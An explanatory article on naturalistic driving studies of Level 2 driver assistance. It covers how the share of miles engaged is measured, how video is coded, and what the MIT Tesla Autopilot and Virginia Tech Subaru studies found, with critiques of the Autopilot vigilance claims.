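# Naturalistic driving studies of how much driving is handed to driver-assistance systems

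## What it means to measure how much driving is handed over

A naturalistic driving study records people's everyday driving over weeks, months or years, with cameras and sensors in the car but no experimenter and no assigned tasks. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) contrasts it with the on-road experiment, where a researcher rides along in a similarly equipped car and asks the driver to do particular things on particular roads. Over the past decade, researchers have used naturalistic studies of cars that can steer and keep their speed while the driver watches to find out how much of their driving people hand to the system, and whether they still supervise it while it drives. A log of when the system was on can answer the first question. The second requires a view of the driver, because the log may be the same whether the driver spends an hour watching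 the road or reading messages.

### What a level of automation describes

These drivers can hand over driving mainly through two functions, adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead, but it does not steer. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation* gives either function alone as an example of Level 1, and both together in a freeway traffic jam as an example of Level 2.

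The level numbers come from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary. At Level 0 the person does all the sustained driving, even if the car has automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 (partial automation) it controls both while the driver supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, including monitoring the road. In the older SAE wording given in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 3 system relies on a person to respond to a request to intervene, while a Level 4 system can handle the driving even if nobody responds. Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (2026) uses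 Waymo's cars as its Level 4 example.

SAE International defines a level of driving automation by the roles that the design assigns to the person and to the system, and warns that actual conduct may differ. For example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for supervising the system, but researchers have to measure whether drivers actually do so.

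A higher level of automation does not mean a more capable car. Until recently the German Level 3 systems worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways, according to S&P Global's market analysis *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The limits are narrow partly because the manufacturer is liable while such a system is driving. BMW is discontinuing its version in this year's 7 Series facelift, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Meanwhile, hands-free Level 2 systems, which leave liability with the driver, have spread. United Nations rules agreed in January 2026 let assistance systems start a lane change or an overtaking manoeuvre without separate approval from the driver, according to Vezess' Hungarian news report *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026). These systems are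 still legally Level 2, and the driver is responsible for the manoeuvre. A person who uses Level 2 for nine miles in ten has handed over steering and speed control for those miles but is still responsible for the driving throughout.

### Installed, available, engaged

SAE International defines the level of automation by which features are engaged at the time, so a car sold with a Level 2 system is at Level 0 whenever the driver has every feature switched off.

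A driver-assistance system is installed if the car has it, available if conditions allow the driver to switch it on, and engaged if it is controlling the car. Availability depends on the car as well as the road. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent ten cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 120 drivers for four weeks each. They counted a system as available when the car was above the system's activation speed on a road with visible lane markings. The activation speed for steering ranged from 20 mph in the Tesla Model S to 45 mph in the Infiniti Q50, so at 35 mph on the same road, steering was available in the Tesla but not in the Infiniti. A system can also be available where its use isn't recommended. Manufacturers intended these systems for highways in clear weather, but Russell and colleagues note that a system meant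 only for highways may work anywhere with lane markings.

### The share of miles engaged, and of what

The basic measure is a fraction:

**share of miles engaged = miles driven with the system engaged ÷ total miles in a stated denominator**

The share of driving handed over depends largely on whether driving is counted in miles, hours or trips. Consider a driver who makes five trips in a week. One is a 60-mile motorway drive that takes an hour, with the system on throughout. The other four are town trips of 5 miles and 15 minutes each, on streets where the system will not switch on. The system is on for 75% of the miles, 50% of the hours and 20% of the trips.

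| Denominator | Engaged | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles on roads where the system works | 60 miles | 60 miles | 100% |
| All miles | 60 miles | 80 miles | 75% |
| Driving time | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 50% |
| Trips with any use | 1 trip | 5 trips | 20% |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The share of eligible miles shows how much drivers use the system where it is available, while the share of all miles also depends on where they live and work. Counting miles gives more weight to fast roads, where these systems are mostly used. Time is a better base for studying attention because glances are measured in seconds, whatever the speed. Counting trips treats a minute of use the same as an hour, so it reflects habit more than the amount of use.

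In the study by Russell and colleagues, the share of driving handed over depends on which miles are included and what counts as handing over. Their drivers covered 216,585 miles, of which 163,226 were above 40 mph. Steering and speed control were both active for 70,384 miles, which is 32.5% of all miles or 43.1% of the miles above 40 mph. Just one of the two functions was active for another 50,454 miles. If any assistance counts as handing over, the share above 40 mph rises to 74.0%. Russell and colleagues wrote that above this speed drivers "typically drove with both features active". That is accurate only if "typically" means the most common of the three states (both, one or none), because both features were active for less than half of those miles.

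Even the 40 mph threshold only approximates when the systems were available. It counts miles driven at 42 mph in the Infiniti, when steering assistance could not yet engage, and excludes slower miles in the Tesla, when it could. Nobody checked the lane markings across the whole data set, and Russell and colleagues call the mileage without active features an estimate. They also recruited people who drove at least 60 miles per weekday, so the all-miles figure describes heavy commuters. The same caution applies to other headline numbers, such as the 34.8% of miles that MIT researchers found for Autopilot in Tesla owners' cars.

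### Averaging over miles or over drivers

With more than one driver there is a further choice. Take two invented drivers. Driver A has the system engaged for 600 of 1,000 miles, or 60%, and driver B for 10 of 200 miles, or 5%. Adding up the miles first gives a pooled share of 610 ÷ 1,200, which is 50.8%. Averaging the two drivers' own shares gives 32.5%. (That this equals the all-miles figure from Russell and colleagues is a coincidence; theirs is a pooled share.)

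The gap has a simple source. The pooled share weights each driver by miles driven, and the mean of the drivers' shares gives everyone the same weight. If m is a driver's mileage and s that driver's share, then

**pooled share − mean of drivers' shares = covariance of m and s ÷ mean of m**

where the covariance is taken over all the drivers in the sample. In the example it is 110 miles and the mean mileage is 600, which gives the missing 18.3 percentage points. When people who drive a lot also use the system a lot, pooling pushes the figure up. When heavy drivers use it less than others, pooling pulls the figure down, and with no association the two averages agree.

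Pooling suits questions about traffic, such as how many of the miles on a road have a system in control. For questions about people, the per-driver mean is a better starting point, but it needs to be reported with the spread, because neither A nor B is close to 32.5%.

A single study can weight drivers by mileage in one result and about equally in another. Russell and colleagues pooled their mileage but capped their samples of behaviour at twelve 15-second clips per driver for each state of the system, because they wanted to draw conclusions about drivers. A frequent user and an occasional one could therefore count about equally in the results on behaviour but very unequally in the mileage. Multiplying the mileage by the rate of a behaviour, for example to estimate the total miles that people drove on assistance while doing something else, would mix the two weightings.

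### Two meanings of "disengagement"

Researchers use "disengage" for two nearly opposite events. In the title of *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), it means switching the system off. That paper cites a 2021 paper by Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino on "driver disengagement", which means the driver's withdrawal from the task. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) uses both senses within a few paragraphs, in the phrases "less driver engagement", a possible effect of automation, and "disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot", during which an earlier study looked at glances. Russell and colleagues use both senses in a single sentence about an alert that keeps the driver engaged while the steering stays engaged.

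Here, "disengagement" means only that the system stops controlling the car, and a driver's lapse of attention is called "inattention." The distinction matters because drivers often return to the task when the system disengages.

### From crashes to whole trips

Naturalistic driving studies are older than the driver-assistance systems they now measure. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) describes the first instrumented-vehicle study designed mainly to collect naturalistic data on a large scale. The team equipped 100 cars around Washington, DC, 78 of them privately owned, and recorded 241 drivers over about 2,000,000 miles and almost 43,000 hours. They wanted to learn why crashes happen, which is hard to learn from police reports, because these rely on the memory of people who may be shocked, injured or afraid of prosecution, or from test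 tracks, because people drive differently on them. Dingus, who directed the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, said in Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) that the available data had been "pretty limited". His team set triggers, such as very hard braking, and each time one was met, software saved video from 60 seconds before to 30 seconds after for trained coders to judge. They fully coded 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 lesser incidents. In almost 80% of the crashes, the driver had looked away from the road ahead just before the conflict began, whereas earlier estimates had put distraction at around 25%.

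Dingus and colleagues had meant their study partly as a pilot, and the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) used the approach on a far larger scale. It recorded more than 3,500 volunteers at sites in six US states, over about 35 million miles and more than a million hours of video, according to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*. The purpose was again to study the driver's part in crashes. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports that analysts ran a dozen trigger algorithms over 5,512,900 trip files and, after checking by hand, kept 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Totals vary by source, and *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* gives more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes. For comparison, the analysts drew 20,000 samples of ordinary driving, stratified by participant and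 by time driven. Estimates of drivers' side tasks in SHRP 2 used a six-second window, according to Russell and colleagues. At that length, the 20,000 samples total about 33 hours, or roughly one part in 30,000 of the video.

Analysing only the moments flagged by triggers such as hard braking was sensible for studying crashes. It does not work for assistance systems, because a driver can use one for an hour, calmly switching it on and off, without ever braking hard enough to be flagged. When Fridman and colleagues set up MIT's study of Teslas and other cars, they argued that earlier projects had left most of their recordings unanalysed, and that understanding automation required looking at entire trips to see when and where people turn the system on, how long they use it, and when control passes between driver and system.

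Their argument is strongest for studying sequences of events. A random sample of moments, weighted by driving time, would be enough to estimate the share of driving time with assistance engaged, and SHRP 2's samples of ordinary driving had roughly that design. But a six-second sample cannot show how long a spell of assisted driving lasted, or what the driver was doing ten minutes before taking the wheel back. Russell and colleagues compromised by measuring mileage from the continuous record and behaviour from short clips.

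## How cars are instrumented and recordings are coded

Studies use software to calculate the share of miles driven with assistance engaged from data collected by a recorder in the car. For anything about the driver's conduct, they also rely on people watching video. An error at any of these stages carries through to the published figures.

### One trip, from ignition to dataset

In the MIT study, Fridman and colleagues record data with RIDER, a small single-board computer in the boot. Hidden cables connect it to the car's diagnostic port and to three or four webcams. Three film the driver's face, the driver's body and the road ahead. In some cars a fourth films the instrument cluster (the display of speed and warning icons) to capture information that the team cannot get from the car's electronics. RIDER also has a GPS receiver accurate to within 5 metres and a motion sensor for acceleration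 and rotation.

Besides the video, the most useful data source is the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, the internal network over which a car's control units exchange messages. RIDER reads these messages without transmitting any of its own, which minimizes the risk of interfering with the car.

When the driver starts the car, a microcontroller detects a particular CAN message and switches on the recorder, RIDER. RIDER creates a folder for the trip and writes each stream of data to its own file, with timestamps from a common clock. It also sends short encrypted status reports over the mobile network. These include the free space on its drive, so staff know when to collect a full drive and copy the trips to a server.

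The team then cleans the data by repairing minor faults, such as an incomplete last line in a file, and removing trips that it cannot or should not use. These include trips in which the car never moved, trips shorter than 30 seconds, trips without camera or CAN files, trips with a driver who has not consented, and trips that a participant asks to have deleted. Dropping very short trips hardly affects the share of miles driven with assistance, though it can raise the share of trips in which assistance is used. Deletions that depend on the driver's conduct are a bigger worry, because someone who asks the team to delete an embarrassing drive, or who unplugs a camera before picking up a phone, removes evidence of the behaviour that researchers are looking for.

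Software then lines up the streams. It keeps the part of the trip when all the cameras were running and puts their frames on a common timeline at 30 frames per second. A camera may drop to 15 frames per second in poor light, in which case the software repeats frames to fill the gaps. It then pairs each frame with the CAN values that have the nearest timestamp. The resulting table has one row for every thirtieth of a second, during which a car at 60 mph travels about 0.9 metres. An analyst calculates the miles driven with the system engaged by adding up the distance covered in the rows where it was on.

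In 37 months, Fridman and colleagues recorded 122 drivers, 29 vehicles, 511,638 miles and 7.1 billion video frames. Twenty-three of the vehicles were Tesla Model S or Model X cars. The face cameras recorded 2.2 billion of the frames, or about 20,000 hours at 30 frames per second, which implies a plausible average speed of 25 mph.

These totals are years old, and the consortium that runs the study has kept recording, but two recent accounts from MIT give no new count of drivers or miles. *Building an understanding of how drivers interact with emerging vehicle technologies* (2024) calls the dataset one of the largest of its kind, and *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025) mentions hundreds of terabytes. In MIT Supply Chain Frontiers' *The Road to Vehicle Automation* (2025), the consortium's co-director Bruce Mehler recalled that the project was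 for a long time the second-largest user of storage on campus, probably behind astrophysics. The data from the 100-Car study took up only 6.4 terabytes, according to the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI). Sharper video probably explains much of the difference.

### Recovering when the system was engaged

Researchers can use data from the car's CAN bus to find out whether the system was on, but they often have to work out what the messages mean for each model because manufacturers publish little about them. MIT stores the raw messages even when nobody can yet decode them, so analysts can work out years later when the system was engaged. If an analyst mistakes a "ready" signal for an "active" one, every trip in that model will show too much assisted driving. A software update could also change what a message means halfway through a study.

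In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 from MIT for a month. The cars ran twelve software versions during the study, from 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3. The researchers used CAN data to code Autopilot as either on or off. "Off" included driving with adaptive cruise control alone, which Russell and colleagues would have counted as having one feature active.

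Virginia Tech's team also used the dashboard to tell whether a feature was engaged. Before the study, researchers drove each model on public roads, filmed its dashboard icons and trained a machine-vision algorithm to recognise them. In the Audi Q7, for example, the icons are white when a feature is on standby and green when it is active. This method does not depend on the manufacturer's codes, and it records what the driver was shown. But glare, darkness or an obstruction can hide an icon or distort its colour, and researchers must retrain the algorithm if the display is redesigned.

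Misreading a small share of video frames distorts a count of disengagements far more than the share of time engaged. If the system is on for a full hour (108,000 frames) and the algorithm wrongly reads one frame in 10,000 as "off", the time engaged will be only 0.01% too low, but the log may contain about eleven false disengagements. Analysts can remove most of these by counting only changes of state that last for, say, half a second, but this also removes any real disengagements that were shorter. Comparing the video with CAN bus data from the same trips is a better safeguard, because their errors have different causes, such as glare on the display and misunderstood CAN messages.

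### Sampled clips and whole trips

To find out what the driver was doing, as well as when the system was on, Virginia Tech had trained coders review epochs, which are short stretches cut from the continuous recording. For ordinary driving, Russell and colleagues picked random moments in each state of the system and took the 10 seconds before and the 5 seconds after, which gave them 3,430 epochs, or about 14 hours of video. They added 449 takeover requests and all 71 crashes and near-crashes. The coders watched the epochs at 15 frames per second and followed a written dictionary to record where the driver looked, any side tasks, the traffic and the weather.

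Fridman and colleagues turned to algorithms to cover entire trips. Coding 2.2 billion frames of face video by hand would be hugely expensive, even for glance direction, which is one of the cheaper things to code. Algorithms can also go through the video again whenever a new finding changes what researchers look for. The team planned to use neural networks to estimate the driver's glance direction and body position, label the road scene, and read the instrument cluster. People would still label the examples used to train the networks and review data by hand.

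A sample of 14 hours gives noisy estimates, which improve as the sample grows, but an algorithm's errors may not average out however much video it processes. Suppose drivers look away from the road 10% of the time, and a classifier correctly detects 90% of the frames with off-road glances but also wrongly flags 5% of the other frames. It will report 13.5% (9% correct detections plus 4.5% false alarms). Analysts can correct for this if they know both error rates, but only if those rates are the same with assistance on and off. Drivers who sit back and lower their heads once the car is steering may be harder to classify, and the algorithm could then show a difference between assisted and manual driving where none exists.

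Researchers still code video by hand even when they have recordings of whole trips. Mueller and colleagues had annotators label glances, hands and activities frame by frame in MIT recordings, but only from 10 seconds before each sequence of attention reminders to 10 seconds after it. By the average lengths they report, the 3,858 sequences come to at most 25 hours of video, from 12,161 miles of driving on Autopilot. These segments are good for studying how drivers respond to reminders, but they cannot show how often drivers look away or let go of the wheel in general. At the time, Autopilot issued reminders when it detected too little force on the steering wheel, so the segments over-represent moments when drivers had their hands off it or were holding it lightly.

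### How long a clip lasts and what counts as a task

Coders mark an epoch as containing a side task if the driver does the task at any point in it. Longer epochs are therefore more likely to be marked, even if drivers behave the same way. Russell and colleagues found side tasks in 62% of their 15-second epochs, compared with about 52% of the 6-second samples in SHRP 2. When they cut their own epochs to 6 seconds, the figure fell to 53%, so epoch length accounts for nearly all of the gap between the studies.

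Neither percentage is the share of time that drivers spent on side tasks. A simple model gives a rough idea of that share. Let p be the share of time spent on tasks, and suppose that a driver who is not doing one starts at a constant rate r. The chance of seeing a task in a window of w seconds is then

**P(w) = 1 − (1 − p) × e^(−rw)**

The formula gives 53% for 6-second epochs and 62% for 15-second epochs only if p is about 46% and an idle driver starts a new task after 42 seconds on average. With the same values, 87% of one-minute epochs would be coded as containing a side task. Real tasks come in bursts, so 46% is only an approximation, but any share of epochs needs to be reported with the epoch length.

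How a study defines a non-driving task matters as much as how long its epochs are. Russell and colleagues counted using or monitoring the instrument panel as a non-driving task, and found it in about 10% of epochs. They noted that a driver supervising the system would also do this, because the panel shows whether the system is on. Mueller and colleagues counted looking at or touching the car's central screen as a driving-related activity. The Model 3 shows speed, Autopilot status, maps and music on a single screen, and the annotators could not tell which of these a driver was looking at. Mueller and colleagues found non-driving activities in 55% of the epochs they could code. This figure is not comparable with Russell and colleagues' 62%, because the two studies differ in how they chose their epochs, how long the epochs lasted and what they counted as a task.

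### Checking the coders

Coders get tired and interpret ambiguous video differently. Virginia Tech limited shifts to six hours to keep its coders alert. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, a second, senior annotator reviewed a random 30% of the epochs, and a lead annotator at MIT reviewed another 10%. Mueller and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed. Review can catch mistakes, but if the reviewer can see the original labels, it is a weaker test than double coding, in which two people code the same clip without seeing each other's work.

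Even with double coding, a raw percentage of agreement can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. Say two coders each mark phone use in 5% of clips and agree on 92% of all clips. That sounds good, but they would agree on 90.5% if each had marked clips at random at that rate. Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement statistic, corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

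If two coders each mark 5% of clips as phone use, they would agree on 90.5% of all clips by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, Cohen's kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of every five clips that one coder marks as phone use, the other marks only one. Coders also need to agree on when each glance starts and ends, because a few frames can decide whether it passes the common two-second threshold.

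Sometimes there is nothing to agree on because the video is unusable. Darkness and sunglasses hid many drivers' eyes from Mueller and colleagues, and the problem was worst in the most serious events:

| Type of event | Epochs | Glances not codable |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminder only | 3,786 | 32% |
| Reminder that escalated | 72 | 58% |
| Escalation that ended in a lockout | 16 | 69% |

The 72 escalated reminders include the lockouts, after which the driver cannot use Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues left incomplete epochs out of the analysis of driver behaviour, and say that including them did not substantially change the patterns. That is reassuring for the thousands of ordinary reminders, but much less so for the lockouts, because only five lockout epochs have usable glance data.

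### Who agrees to be recorded

Everyone in these studies volunteered. MIT recruited through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth, and its long-term participants had to let the team install equipment in their own cars. People who buy a Tesla early and read forums about it probably use Autopilot more, and know more about it, than later buyers. MIT also lent out cars and wanted borrowers who commuted on particular highways, which favours use of the system too. Twelve of the 14 drivers Mueller and colleagues studied were men.

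Virginia Tech balanced its sample by sex and age, but took only people aged 25 to 54 from the Washington, DC, area. Because the leased cars counted as state vehicles, drivers also had to meet the driving-record requirements for state employees. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that their drivers were probably safer than average. The study's setup may also have raised the share of miles driven with assistance engaged. Participants earned more if they drove over 1,200 miles, though they earned nothing extra for using the assistance. Each car also had a toll transponder for the region's express lanes, where drivers could more easily reach the speeds at which the systems work.

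The cameras themselves may change how people drive. Russell and colleagues write that drivers adapt to them in less than an hour, citing the 100-Car study by Dingus and colleagues. If so, the effect over a month is negligible. But that study was about ordinary driving, and researchers have no recordings of the same people without cameras, so they can't check whether behaviour that settles down has returned to normal. Some drivers clearly weren't inhibited. A few of Virginia Tech's participants deliberately kept their hands off the wheel to see how the car would respond, often while explaining it to a passenger, and one of the Model 3 drivers was locked out of Autopilot 12 times. Others may still have left their phones alone because of the camera, and researchers couldn't tell this from the data.

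Drivers sign a consent form approved by an ethics board, and MIT puts warning labels on the windows to inform passengers who have not signed one. Virginia Tech allowed only the consenting participant to drive the car. It recorded sound continuously, but said it wanted to learn how often and for how long people used their phones, not what they talked about. It also kept coders' own phones out of the room to prevent leaks of driver video. Full members of MIT's consortium, which include companies, may use its data for their own internal purposes.

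### Why drivers are the unit of inference

Millions of frames from 14 drivers provide evidence about only those 14 people. Mueller and colleagues recorded an average of 276 alerts per driver, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few drivers produced a large part of the total. One of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the lockout count depended heavily on who volunteered.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If each driver contributes m observations, and two observations of the same driver have a correlation of ρ, then N observations are worth only

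**N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

independent ones. With an assumed correlation of just 0.1, the 3,858 alerts are worth about 135. More alerts from the same 14 people could never raise this above 140. Mueller and colleagues allow for differences between drivers by giving each one a separate baseline in their statistical models. However, a separate baseline does not allow for drivers who change at different speeds, so their confidence intervals for changes from week to week may be too narrow.

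The same reasoning shows how precisely a small study can measure the average driver's share of miles engaged. Suppose the share varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. This is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a behaviour that some people use constantly and others hardly at all (if shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would be 29 points). The 95% confidence interval for the mean extends on each side by

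**t × s ÷ √n**

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of drivers and t is a multiplier that depends on n. For 14 drivers, t is 2.16 and the result is 2.16 × 25 ÷ 3.74, or about 14 points. A measured mean of 40% would be compatible with anything from 26% to 54%.

| Drivers | 95% interval on the mean share |
|---|---|
| 14 | ± 14.4 points |
| 24 | ± 10.6 points |
| 60 | ± 6.5 points |
| 120 | ± 4.5 points |

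Recording the same people for longer barely narrows the interval. If each driver's share also fluctuates by 15 points from week to week, the interval is ± 15.1 points after a month of recording and ± 14.5 after a full year. Long recordings have other uses, such as catching rare events and following how individual drivers change. The interval also doesn't account for bias in recruitment. If early adopters use the system more than other owners, recruiting more early adopters will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be too high for owners as a whole.

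Comparing car models requires even more drivers. With 14 drivers in each of two models and the same spread, the interval on the measured difference is ± 19 points, so a 15-point difference in average use would be indistinguishable from chance. Russell and colleagues had 24 drivers for each of their five models, which would still leave about ± 15 points on a comparison between any two, and they reported their results for all the models together.

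## Recordings of owners' own cars over months and years

Recordings made in people's own cars also have small samples. Unlike drivers in loan studies, though, these drivers aren't trying out an unfamiliar car, and the cameras can run for a year or more, long after the novelty of the system has worn off. In two American projects, MIT researchers found that Tesla owners used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles, and Virginia Tech researchers found that Subaru drivers used Level 2 features for about 32% of their time on certain trips. The Subaru figure is 14.7% when calculated on the same basis as MIT's.

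### About a third of miles on Autopilot

MIT's first figure came in May 2018, while the study was still running. Thirty-four owners of 22 Teslas had used Autopilot for 36% of their miles, according to *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, 2018). There were more owners than cars because some were couples. The team's 2019 paper, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, gave a figure of 34.8%. The cars covered 323,384 miles in total, according to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, so about 112,500 miles were on Autopilot.

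The 36% and 34.8% figures come from the same continuing study, which has so few drivers that the uncertainty is far larger than 1.2 percentage points. The difference is therefore not evidence that owners were losing interest.

The owners drove the Model S and Model X, Tesla's expensive early models. Tesla launched Autopilot in 2015, and Rei reports that fewer than a quarter of the cars had second-generation Autopilot hardware. Most of the miles were also driven on older software. The result therefore applies mainly to first-generation Autopilot, which differed greatly from what Tesla sells now.

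Use varied widely between owners. Della Cava reports that some never engaged Autopilot, though most used it regularly. The 34.8% is pooled across owners, so it may not be close to any particular owner's share.

Drivers used Autopilot most at highway speeds and next most between 25 and 45 mph, according to Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab, whom della Cava quotes. In a review of earlier work, Perez, Terranova and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, write that the MIT drivers used the system mainly on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, but also a good deal on local roads. They cite a separate 2020 paper by Morando and others, which found that Autopilot accounted for about 70% of highway miles. If that figure applied to the MIT drivers, highways would make up at most half of their miles, because Autopilot's 34.8% share of all miles is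 about half of 70%. A Tesla owner could therefore use Autopilot for most highway driving and still do about two-thirds of all driving by hand.

### How the MIT team tested vigilance

The MIT team also studied whether drivers were still supervising, and called what they measured "functional vigilance". According to the definition quoted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive*, this is the ability to detect critical signals and to judge when and where to hand control to the system and take it back. A driver who switches Autopilot off before a difficult junction shows functional vigilance, even if nothing dangerous happens there.

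The test started from disengagements. The team collected 18,928 of them, or about one for every six miles on Autopilot. By the breakdown in Perez and colleagues, drivers initiated 18,800 by braking, steering or using the Autopilot stalk. The system initiated the other 128, of which 115 involved an alert to take over immediately and 13 an alert to put hands on the wheel. (Perez and colleagues print the total as 18,938, but their own components add up to 18,928.)

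Annotators then looked at each disengagement for a "tricky situation", meaning one that could have led to damage, injury or death if the driver had not attended to it. They found one in about 46% of cases. For each of these, several people compared the timing of the driver's response with the critical signal until they agreed on whether it was in time. Rei gives these results:

| Driver's response | Share of tricky situations |
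|---|---|
| Anticipatory: acted before the situation developed | 90.6% |
| Timely: reacted quickly once it had | 4.5% |
| Late or missed | 0% |
| Other | 4.9% |

The abstract of *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* describes the driver as functionally vigilant in every case, which would have to include the roughly 425 responses labelled "other".

The paper's abstract gives 8,729 tricky situations, while Rei gives 8,682. The difference of 47 matches the number of system-initiated disengagements that Perez and colleagues list as following a tricky situation. Most likely, 8,729 is the full count and 8,682 covers only the cases in which the driver ended the assistance. Both counts work out to about one tricky situation per 13 Autopilot miles. Perez and colleagues quote one per 9.2 miles, which would mean over 12,000 situations, far more than either count.

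### What a sample of disengagements leaves out

The most serious problem with this test is that the driver has usually just acted when a disengagement occurs. If Autopilot drifted towards the next lane and then corrected itself while the driver was reading a message, there was no disengagement, so nobody annotated the event.

Suppose that Autopilot meets 10,000 tricky situations. In 9,000 of them, the driver is watching and takes over in time. In the other 1,000, the driver is looking at a phone, and the danger passes because the system handles it or another car moves away. Researchers who look only at disengagements will find the 9,000 timely responses and none of the 1,000 misses. The MIT figures contain no evidence that drivers missed a tenth of tricky situations, but the test could give a perfect score even if they had.

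Lapses that ended in a late, panicked takeover could enter the sample, but the team found none. This is evidence that these drivers were not often caught out, but it leaves the true rate uncertain. If an event never occurs in N independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ N. For 8,729 situations, that limit is one late response in 2,900, or one per 37,500 Autopilot miles. However, the situations weren't independent. If situations involving the same driver had a correlation of 0.1, the 8,729 situations from 34 drivers would be equivalent to only about 330 independent ones. The limit would then be about one late response in 110 situations, or one per 1,400 miles.

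The many anticipatory responses can also be interpreted in more than one way. An owner who drives the same road to work every day knows where Autopilot struggles. In the discussion below Rei's summary, a commenter who claimed to be one of the participants wrote that the system handled hillcrests poorly, which explained many of his disengagements. Switching Autopilot off before a familiar hill is sensible and probably safe. It shows that the driver has learned the system's limits, but not that he was watching the road for the ten minutes before the hill, or that he would notice a new hazard where Autopilot had always worked.

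Annotators also had to judge what would have happened if the driver hadn't acted, which is harder when the driver acted early. The annotators worked until they agreed, so the final labels don't show how often their first judgements differed.

Another possible sign of vigilance was that Autopilot rarely turned itself off, accounting for only 0.5% of nearly 20,000 disengagements in the interim data. Della Cava took this to suggest that the group wasn't abusing Autopilot, since abuse would have set off warnings. But a driver who responds to a warning by touching the wheel keeps Autopilot on, so that warning isn't counted among the disengagements. Reminders can be frequent even when few of them end the assistance, as in the borrowed Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, although those cars ran different software.

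A stronger test would use the road video to find tricky situations, whether or not Autopilot disengaged, and then check what the driver was doing. Random samples of assisted driving would also help. Other MIT researchers later modelled drivers' glances in the same recordings, and Electrek reported a noticeable decrease in attention with Autopilot on.

### Volunteers, cameras and peer review

In his article in The Drive, Edward Niedermeyer argued that the Tesla owners MIT found through online forums were often fans of the company or held its shares. They would have had a reason to drive carefully on camera, since a good result would help Tesla.

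Drivers who want to make Tesla look good might pay more attention, but they would have to keep doing so for months. The commenter who claimed to be a participant said he had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre. He guessed that he remembered the cameras and paid extra attention about 1% of the time. This is one person's impression, and he probably couldn't keep track of how often he forgot the cameras.

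Niedermeyer also objected that MIT had screened its short-term participants and given them more training than a buyer gets. This probably matters little for the Tesla results. The short-term participants borrowed MIT's cars, and in describing their training, Fridman and colleagues name the Volvo and Cadillac systems but not Autopilot. The owners were paid volunteers, but MIT paid each car's main driver for time spent on installation, maintenance, data retrieval and questionnaires, not for miles driven.

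The team had posted the paper on an MIT website without peer review, and Niedermeyer doubted that it would have passed. He disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this had affected his view of the work. The counts may still be sound. A referee would have been most likely to question the inference from "drivers responded in time when they took over" to "drivers maintained vigilance".

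The MIT researchers were more careful than much of the coverage. According to Niedermeyer, they acknowledged that Tesla owners are unusually tech-savvy, that the sample had no high-risk groups such as teenage drivers, and that problems might appear over longer periods. They also raised doubts about the labelling of tricky situations, how they had measured functional vigilance, and how it relates to actual safety. On the project's web page, as quoted in the forum thread *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on Autopilot*, they wrote that drivers "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance", which is a weaker claim than the abstract's and fits the evidence better.

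These caveats partly answer the criticism about who took part, because the team never claimed that its drivers represented everyone. They are a weaker answer to the criticism about how disengagements were sampled, because admitting that a measure is imperfect doesn't show how many lapses it missed.

The team offered two explanations for its result: drivers learned the system's limits by using it, and they met tricky situations often enough not to trust it too much. If the second is right, vigilance could fall as the system improves, because a driver who has to step in every 13 miles has more reason to watch than one who has to every 1,000. Niedermeyer expected vigilance to fall over time, and quoted Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have grown complacent.

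### The Virginia Tech Subarus

The Virginia Tech project covered more ordinary cars. *VTTI L2 Naturalistic Driving Study* (Hankey, Bedwell and colleagues, 2024) describes this self-funded effort to record how people use driver assistance now that it has spread beyond luxury models. The full collection has 249 vehicles, but Perez and colleagues analysed only the 47 whose internal network let software detect when the features were on. All 47 were Subarus sold between 2017 and 2021, such as the Forester and Outback. The team tried to use dashboard video to tell when the features were on in the other cars, but this produced no data for the analysis.

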